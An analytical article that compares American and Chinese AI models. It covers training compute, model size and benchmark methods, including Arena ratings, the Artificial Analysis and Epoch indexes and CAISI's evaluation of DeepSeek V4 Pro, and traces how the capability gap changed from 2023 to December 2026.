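A larger model can also take less compute to train. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. K2 has over 50% more total parameters than V3, but its main training run took slightly less compute.

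Epoch publishes estimates for many other models and labels each estimate with a confidence level. The last column of the table gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 136.5 |
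| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |

By these estimates, OpenAI used about 19 times as much compute for GPT-5 as DeepSeek did for V3, and xAI used almost 150 times as much for Grok 4. Epoch labels both American figures speculative, so both ratios are very rough. Epoch gives no estimate for Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5.

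More compute did not reliably produce a higher score. GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, and R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth. Still, the two highest-scoring models in the table are American, and each used several times more compute than any Chinese model.

The rule gives only a rough idea for K3, because the result depends on how much data Moonshot used. With 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, it would come to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 and a third of the guess for GPT-5. Compute also goes further than it used to. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* claims that changes in design and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. (Xinhua reported this as an increase of 250 percent, which would mean 3.5 times.)

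The six-operations rule also leaves out most post-training, which has become a much larger part of the work. It also assumes that each active parameter is used once per token, but GLM-5.4's looped layers use theirs more than once. 송 (2026), a Korean journalist, points out in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* that Z.ai has backed its claim to match much larger models only with figures from a 30-billion-parameter test model. If looping works as well at full size, parameter counts will become even less useful for comparing models.

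### When the smaller model scores higher

In September 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion parameters, overtook the company's own 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index at about a quarter of the price per token. An October update raised V4.1 Flash's score from 40 to 45, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. Kimi K3, which is five times as large and uses more than six times as many parameters per token, scored 44 on the same index. DeepSeek had three more months to work on its model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the progress made in that time evidently outweighed Kimi K3's advantage of more than two trillion parameters.

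K3 and K3.1 Pro are a closer comparison because they differ only in training. Franzen reports that the score rose from 44 to 55 with no increase in parameters. Most of the improvement was in carrying out long tasks. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, the score rose from 13% to 67%. It rose only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and from 23% to 25% on a physics test.

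Epoch gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters, almost the same score as the Thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion. This comparison is weaker evidence because the smaller model is a reasoning model and the tested version of Qwen3-Max is not. Epoch's error range for Qwen3-Max is also wide, at about 140 to 153.

Size may matter more for knowledge than for skill. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* links how much a model can store to its total parameters. The results in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the developers of a different model from Moonshot's K2, fit this idea. The model, which has 375 billion parameters with 23 billion active, came first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks. It did worse on expert-level science questions and on a test of how many facts a model gets right. The small gains from K3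 to K3.1 Pro on academic questions also fit the idea, but neither case separates the effect of size from that of training data.

K3.1 Pro was both the largest and the highest-scoring open-weight model when its weights came out, so size and capability sometimes go together. But K3 was already the same size in July, and by October a model a fifth as large had outscored K3.

### What size does reveal

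A very large model is evidence of ambition and engineering skill, because its developer has to divide it among many chips and keep the training stable for weeks. Moonshot reports that it trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a "loss spike", a sudden jump in the model's error that can force engineers to go back to an earlier copy. The company also plainly values size for its own sake. In its blog post on K3, it notes that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months.

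Total size also determines how much memory a host needs. Moonshot stores most of K3's parameters in four bits each, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3 would take 18 of them. Five of the newer B300s would be enough, but would leave little room for the text users send. A host needs that memory however few users it has, which favours companies with enough customers to keep the chips busy. A hospital or small firm that wants to run a model privately would find V4.1 Flash far more practical.

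Active size has more effect on the cost of each answer, and open-weight models aren't always cheap. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked K3 second on a test of office work, but found that it cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took almost an hour per task. In October, a task on the main index cost an average of $2.11 with K3.1 Pro and $0.26 with V4.1 Flash, at the developers' prices, which include any profit they take. K3.1 Pro scored ten points higher, but customers who don't need those points can save almost 90% by using V4.1 Flash.

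The same arithmetic would apply to the very large American models that are rumoured to exist. At four bits per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 5 terabytes of memory, or 18 B300s, for each copy. Serving millions of people would take a very large number of copies, and few companies outside the United States have enough chips for that.

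## How is the gap in capability measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Evaluators measure the gap by testing models, but their results differ widely. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". On 1 May, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, and some from the units.

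Evaluators score models by collecting users' votes, averaging test results, or applying item response theory, a statistical method borrowed from school exams. They can then convert the difference between two scores into a lag in months.

### Votes on Arena

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, the voting site. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's slide report, describes the procedure: a visitor puts the same question to two chatbots and votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win this share of the votes between them:

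win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or 91%.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. With a 39-point lead, Opus would win about 56% of the votes between the two. Stanford divided 39 by 1,464 to get a gap of 2.7%, but that percentage depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary because the win-rate formula uses only the difference between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%, but the win rate would still be about 56%.

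The percentage also makes large gaps look small. In May 2023, GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, by 174 points. Stanford reports this as a 15.2% gap, but GPT-4 would have won about 73% of the votes against Vicuna-13B.

A 56% win rate is a narrow lead, so Stanford is right that Arena's voters had only a slight preference. But voters may not notice an error in a long proof or program, and two models of very different ability can both answer an easy question well. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can improve their Arena ranking by trying out several versions of a model without publishing all the results, and that training on Arena-style conversations raises scores on tests derived from Arena.

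### Weighted indexes

Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same tests and calculates a weighted average of the results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights for the current index:

| Weight | Tests |
|---|---|
| 15% each | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), FrontierCode 2.0 (programming), Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge and avoiding false answers) |
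| 10% each | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks), HLE-Diamond (academic questions), CritPt (physics) |
| 5% each | AutomationBench-AA (business software), GDP.pdf (long documents) |

With these weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro's gain of 54 percentage points over K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 adds 5.4 points to its index score. A company that wanted to move up the index quickly would benefit from working on similar tasks.

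Like the October 2026 revision of the index, an earlier one in June widened a gap between models. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the rankings from 7 June, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 51.5, a gap of 9.9 points. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index, which gave them 56 and 44, a gap of 12 points. MiniMax M3 had been about three points ahead of V4 Pro, but the two were level in version 4.1.

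Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index don't form a single series. Version 4.0 replaced tests that the best models had mastered, which brought the top scores down to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis now charts progress by country using a separate "Progress Index" based on item response theory, according to its *AI Trends*.

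scaling01 objects that the main index takes no account of how difficult each test is, and that tests of agents and short programming tasks made up 58% of it in July. The writer regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. That is a reasonable distinction, though many customers care more about usefulness.

The grading may also introduce bias. On AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the work. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to limit any bias toward models from a judge's own developer, but none of the three is Chinese.

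### Item response theory

An average counts a point on an easy test the same as a point on a hard one. Item response theory instead estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, by finding the values that best predict which models solved which tasks. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap between the tests they take.

CAISI uses the simplest version:

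success probability = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance rises to 88% if the model's ability is two units above the task's difficulty and falls to 12% if it is two units below. Arena uses essentially the same formula, with an opposing model in place of the task.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a model's score on a whole benchmark rather than on single tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply it separates models of similar ability. For example, the machine-learning test WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should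 go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those anchors are as arbitrary as Arena's zero, so a percentage gap on this index would mean just as little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, aims to put model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a single scale.

A single scale assumes that abilities rise and fall together. If one country's models are strong at mathematics but weak at programming, a single number doesn't show this. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) makes this objection to any single "distance" between open and closed models.

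The estimates can also be unstable. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six LLM benchmarks. Methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. CAISI had 35 models, far fewer than the thousands of candidates who take a school exam. The simulations are a reason not to read much into small differences between CAISI's estimates, though they don't show that its ranking is wrong.

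### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks are not public. One is PortBench, which CAISI wrote, and in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside companies may have seen.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
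|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
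| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| **All** | **Ability score** | **1260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

CAISI converts ability into points so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, which means GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

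A 14-fold difference in odds can correspond to a gap of only about 20 percentage points in average score, so it does not mean that GPT-5.5 is fourteen times as good. Suppose a test has three tasks, which V4 solves 99%, 50% and 1% of the time, for an average of 50%. Multiplying the odds by 14 raises these rates to 99.9%, 93% and 12%, but the average rises only to 69% because the easy task has almost no room for improvement and the hard one remains hard. In CAISI's actual results, GPT-5.5 averages 83% and V4 63% when the five domains are weighted equally.

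To estimate the lag, CAISI compared V4 with earlier American models and found it similar to GPT-5, released about eight months before. CAISI adds that, by DeepSeek's own figures, V4 looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's own technical paper, more modestly estimates a gap of three to six months, based on standard reasoning tests on which V4 fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers this broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree by two to five months, not six.

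### The dispute over private tests

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, argue that the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 account for V4's low score. CAISI ran only part of the cyber test on V4 and estimated the rest. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public rankings. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones in capability than Lambert does.

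CAISI's weighting supports their point about the three tests. It weights each domain equally, and each test equally within its domain. Across these nine tests, the cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 each count for a fifth of the total and PortBench for a tenth, so the three carry half the weight. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by at least 33 percentage points on each of the three, and by no more than seven on any of the other six.

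But the other six are not strong evidence that the models are equal. Both models score at least 96% on all three mathematics tests, which are now too easy to separate them. CAISI also committed to the tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick them because V4 did badly on them.

Critics and defenders of private tests disagree mainly about contamination. Questions from a public benchmark can get into a model's training data, and the model may then remember answers rather than work them out. A developer can also train on similar tasks without copying any questions. V4 scored 74% on the public software test and 44% on PortBench, the private one, while GPT-5.5 scored 81% and 78%. V4's larger drop looks like contamination, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell slightly further, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may simply be harder for weaker models.

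*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post that analyzes 17 benchmarks, provides better evidence. Open-weight models were four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. From mid-2024 onwards, the results were almost the same for Chinese open-weight models alone. CAISI's figure of eight months is thus typical of private benchmarks, while DeepSeek's three to six months is typical of public ones.

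Private tests have flaws too. OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and companies can see ARC-AGI questions when evaluators test their closed models. Both kinds of access would favour American companies. Evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosts, whose software sometimes makes a model perform worse than it should. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 itself on rented chips, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score as a check.

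The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, a government body, probably has a political agenda. CAISI has published its formula, weights and most of its tests, so outsiders can check much of its work, though not yet PortBench. Epoch AI, which is independent of the government, gets a similar result, with an average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023.

### Token budgets, tools and prompts

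A test of an agent needs a "harness", the software that lets a model run commands and sends it the results. CAISI used the same simple harness for every model and capped the tokens each could use per task at one million on PortBench and the cyber test and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others. Brand and Lambert object that developers train models to work in fuller harnesses such as Claude Code. They point out that models seem unable to move an application to another programming language when tested in simple set-ups, yet the makers of the programming tool Bun did so with about a million lines of changes.

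The Bun example shows that such tests understate what models can do, but not that they understate Chinese models more than American ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger token budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, mathematics and computer tasks, and that a fixed budget can understate models more as they become more capable. A cap could therefore hide part of the American lead. But a model that needs more tokens for the same work reaches the cap sooner, and scaling01 judges Kimi K3 less efficient than its American competitors. The direction of the bias probably varies by model, so reporting scores at several budgets would be better.

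Artificial Analysis instead lets a reasoning model produce as many tokens as its developer allows. This comes closer to showing each model at its best, but it can compare a model that used few tokens with one that used many.

Even the wording of a prompt affects scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a mathematics prompt recommended by Z.ai, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, a larger difference than the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 on any of the three mathematics tests.

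### Two kinds of lag

A lag in months is easier to understand than a rating, but it can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is the expected time from the release of the leader's best model until the follower matches it.

Suppose the best American model scores 60 in May and 80 in September, and a Chinese model scores 60 in October. The backward-looking lag is five months, the time since an American model reached 60. If Chinese scores then rise by 2.5 points a month, a Chinese model will reach 80 the following June. The forward-looking lag is nine months, the time from September to June.

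Suppose instead that the Chinese model scores 70 in October, a score no American model had exactly matched. The lag is five months if counted from the last weaker American model and one month if counted from the first stronger one. Analysts can report both figures or draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. The LessWrong analysis avoids the problem by setting fixed thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measuring how long after a closed model an open model crosses each one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

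scaling01 calculated several lags for Kimi K3 just after its launch in July 2026:

| Scores used | Kind of lag | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Backward-looking | Nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Backward-looking | Trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Epoch index | Backward-looking | Nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch index | Backward-looking | Trend lines | 6.1 months |
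| Epoch index | Forward-looking, to Claude Mythos Preview | Trend lines | 11 months |

The Epoch figures depend on a preliminary score for K3. The forward-looking figure also depends on a converted score for Mythos Preview and on the assumption that Chinese progress continues at the same rate. The calculation counts from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, but Anthropic's staff had been able to use a version of the model since 24 February. Counting from then would add six weeks to the gap.

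The choice of tests seems to matter more than the statistical method. The newsletter writer datamager applied item response theory to Artificial Analysis data and put K3 at 1846 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1900. The frontier had risen by nearly 1,900 points on that scale in three and a half years, or about 45 a month, so the 54-point gap is little more than one month of average progress. That is close to scaling01's lowest estimate from the ordinary Artificial Analysis index, but far from the Epoch result, which also uses item response theory but with different tests.

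Developers' own choices of benchmarks can be even more favourable. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested cyber skills or very long texts.

Independently chosen tests can also favour a Chinese model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) averaged four tests of programming, research and customer-service work and found K3 ahead of Fable 5. They still prefer Fable for their own daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because developers can train for public benchmarks.

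## Has the gap narrowed or widened since 2023?

The gap shrank from more than a year in 2023 to a few months by early 2025. Since then it has shrunk when a Chinese lab released a strong model and grown when an American lab did. It grew in the autumn of 2026, and by early December the best Chinese models were 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, though only about three months behind in time.

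### The scores side by side

The table gives the best American and Chinese scores at several dates. Most come from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis. The last row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a blog post by the AI researcher Raschka. Each version of the Artificial Analysis (AA) index counts as a separate measure.

| Date | Measure | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap (points) |
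|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Epoch index | Grok 4, 147.4 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 145.8 | 1.6 |
| December 2025 | Epoch index | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 7.7 |
| April 2026 | Epoch index | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | Epoch index | Claude Fable 5, 160 | Kimi K3, 155.5 (outside estimate) | about 4.5 |
| April 2025 | AA version 4.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35 | DeepSeek-V3, 22 | 13 |
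| 20 April 2026 | AA version 4.0 | Three models tied, 57 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 3 |
| 30 April 2026 | AA version 4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
| Early July 2026 | AA version 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| 17 July 2026 | AA version 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| September 2026 | AA version 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | Kimi K3, 44 (GLM-5.3 similar) | 9 or slightly less |
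| 23 October 2026 | AA version 4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5, about 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| 27 October 2026 | AA version 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| Early December 2026 | AA version 5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |
| 3 December 2026 | AA Progress Index | Claude Fable 5.2, 368 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 337 | 31 |

### From 2023 to the spring of 2026

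From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led the Epoch index was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were on average seven months behind over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Some Chinese accounts describe a larger recovery. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, says in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind afterward. Epoch's maximum of 14 months suggests that the earlier figure is too high. The later figure has more support, since Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) also put the US lead at less than three months, down from more than a year.

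The gap reached a low on 25 July 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking came within 1.6 points of Grok 4 on the Epoch index, well inside the margin of error. It widened to 4.2 points two weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and to 7.7 by December.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. This is roughly a comparison between China and the United States. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) found at the end of April that the ten highest-scoring open-weight models were all Chinese, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 also outscored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max on the Epoch index.

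The gap's apparent narrowing from seven months to four may be slightly overstated. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's score five months before K2.6 came out. OpenAI also took more than eight months to gain about eight points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In points, the Chinese models were no closer in April 2026 than they had been in December.

The gap on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 13 points in April 2025 to 6 a year later, while the gap on Epoch's index was between 7 and 8 points at both dates. scaling01 suggests the two differ partly because developers can easily see which skills the Artificial Analysis index tests and train for them.

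The April figures also depend heavily on the date. On 20 April, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) placed the new model three points behind the leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GPT-5.5 came out three days later and doubled the gap.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, the best Chinese model on version 4.1 of the index was GLM-5.2, nine points behind Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57, which was 13 points more than K2.6 and three fewer than Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six labs, including Moonshot and Z.ai, now had a model above 50, up from two in early June.

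K3 did best on office and business tasks. It took first place on the business-software test AutomationBench-AA, with 53%. On AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are all private, Artificial Analysis gave it a rating of 1,543, just behind Fable 5's 1,574. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%. This rate measures how often a model gives a false answer instead of declining to answer.

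Mathematics was a weakness for K3, which trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, in Epoch's preliminary FrontierMath results. From these and other results, scaling01 estimated K3's score on the Epoch index at 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score puts the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months, compared with less than two months on the Artificial Analysis index.

K3 narrowed the gap on both indexes, however, from nine points to three on one and from nearly eight to about four and a half on the other. Epoch's own comparison of open and closed models covers releases only up to May 2026, so scaling01's estimate is the closest thing to an Epoch figure for the summer.

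### A harder test and better American models

By September the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was about nine points again. Half of the increase came from a change in the tests and half from new American models. Under version 4.1 of the index, Fable 5 was three points ahead of K3. Under version 4.3, which has harder programming tasks and more private questions, it was six points ahead, at 50 to 44. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, which added another three points.

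The change in the tests did not affect all American models equally. GPT-5.6 Sol led K3 by two points under version 4.1 and by three under version 4.3.

Kimi K3.1 Pro brought the gap back to three points on 23 October. Four days later, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index, and the gap between K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 widened to 12 points. Neither model had changed, so the nine-point increase came entirely from the new tests.

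The gap has grown since then from 12 points to 18 because of American releases. 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, points out that under version 5 the best American score rose from 58 to 65 in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose from 46 to 47. The Chinese gain came from a change in K3.1 Pro's own score, probably because of a small revision to the index, and not from a better model. MiniMax's M4 only equalled K3.1 Pro's 47.

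Of the 15 points added to the gap since 23 October, nine came from the new tests and six from new American models. Artificial Analysis, which publishes the index, had announced its plans for version 5 in early September, well before K3.1 Pro appeared, which weakens the objection that the publisher created most of the gap. The older version may also have hidden real differences by including tasks that most strong models could do.

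Two tests that were new in version 5 explain more than half of the 12-point gap:

- On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5.5 scored 59% and K3.1 Pro 34%.
- On FrontierCode 2.0, Opus 5.5 scored 46%. K3.1 Pro scored 25%, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), a Chinese technology news article.

The two tests are weighted at 15% each, so together they contribute about seven points (0.15 × 25 + 0.15 × 21 ≈ 6.9). Version 5 also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 in July.

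Contamination can explain only part of the change, even though tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, up from 20% in version 4.1. K3.1 Pro was furthest behind on two tests outside that 60%, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond (a set of academic questions). K3 had also come close to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which is private. The difficulty of the new tasks and the short time developers had to train for them probably mattered more.

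MiniMax M4's results support this reading, since it scored higher than K3.1 Pro on both new tests. IT之家 reports that it scored 43% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where its predecessor M3 had scored less than 1%, and 33% on FrontierCode. On general computer tasks it scored 56% to K3.1 Pro's 68%, so the two ended up level overall.

### The standing in December

On 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on the index. 虎嗅网 lists M4 twelfth, K3.1 Pro thirteenth, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max fifteenth and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 sixteenth. In January, Kimi K2.5 had been fifth, four points behind the leader. *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* (范, 2026) listed GLM-5.3 seventh and K3 ninth as recently as September.

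Model rankings exaggerate the fall because one company can hold several places. If each company counted only once, MiniMax would rank fourth or fifth.

But the American lead now extends to models cheaper than the flagships. GPT-6.2 Sol, which is cheaper than Astra, scores 57, ten points more than any Chinese model. It costs an average of $1.01 per task, compared with $1.74 for M4 and $3.68 for K3.1 Pro. Customers who choose a Chinese model for its low price per token may end up paying more per task.

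### Eighteen points or three months?

An 18-point gap looks large compared with those of the previous year, even though a three-month lag is less than half of Epoch's seven-month average. Raschka calculated the lag from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337, the highest of any open-weight model. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

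Raschka dates each model from the day its weights become public. By this method, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind at its release, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own service since 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights, so the model's lag as a product was 52 days. The open-weight lag then grew from 64 days to 93 only because a month passed without a better open-weight model.

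These lags aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, because K3 also looked closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis data than on Epoch's. Within Raschka's series, though, Chinese labs have become faster at matching American models.

They can do that and still fall further behind in points, because a constant three-month lag means a larger gap in points when American models improve faster. The best American score on the Progress Index rose by 31 points in the 93 days before 3 December. The gap in points matters more to a customer choosing a model today, while the lag in months is more useful for predicting when today's best capabilities will be available from China.

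Other observers still estimate longer lags. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an article the Hoover Institution published in November 2026, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. That range includes CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro but is at least twice the lag Raschka found.

### The claims of a 6% and a 3% gap

Two press reports in 2026 said the gap was the smallest on record, both relying on Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10–15% over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily reported a gap of about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

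ChinaTechNews mentions LiveBench, another ranking of language models, but does not explain how the 6% gap was calculated. The size of the gap depends on the test. In June, GLM-5.2 was 15% below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index.

The percentage gap can also change within days when an index is revised. On 23 October, K3.1 Pro scored about 5% below Opus 5.5 under version 4.3 of the index. On 27 October, under version 5, it scored 21% below. By December, the best Chinese score was 28% below the best American one.

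The 3% claim may have been accurate for the tests that Bloomberg Intelligence used, but it was out of date by December because it came out before version 5 and the November releases. Its main example has also done poorly on the harder tests. Even after an update in mid-October, V4.1 Flash scored 32 on version 5, 45% less than Opus 5.5.

### Why unreleased models make the lead look smaller

Public comparisons date a capability from a model's release, but the company that built the model may have been using it for months. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected organisations got access in April. The public did not get a model of similar ability, Fable 5, until 9 June. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at 161 on the Epoch scale and Fable 5 at 160.

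The delay between staff access and public release was 105 days. A Chinese lab that matched Fable 5 on 9 June would have appeared level with Anthropic, although Anthropic's staff had had access to a similar model since February. The effective delay may be somewhat shorter, because the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced in April.

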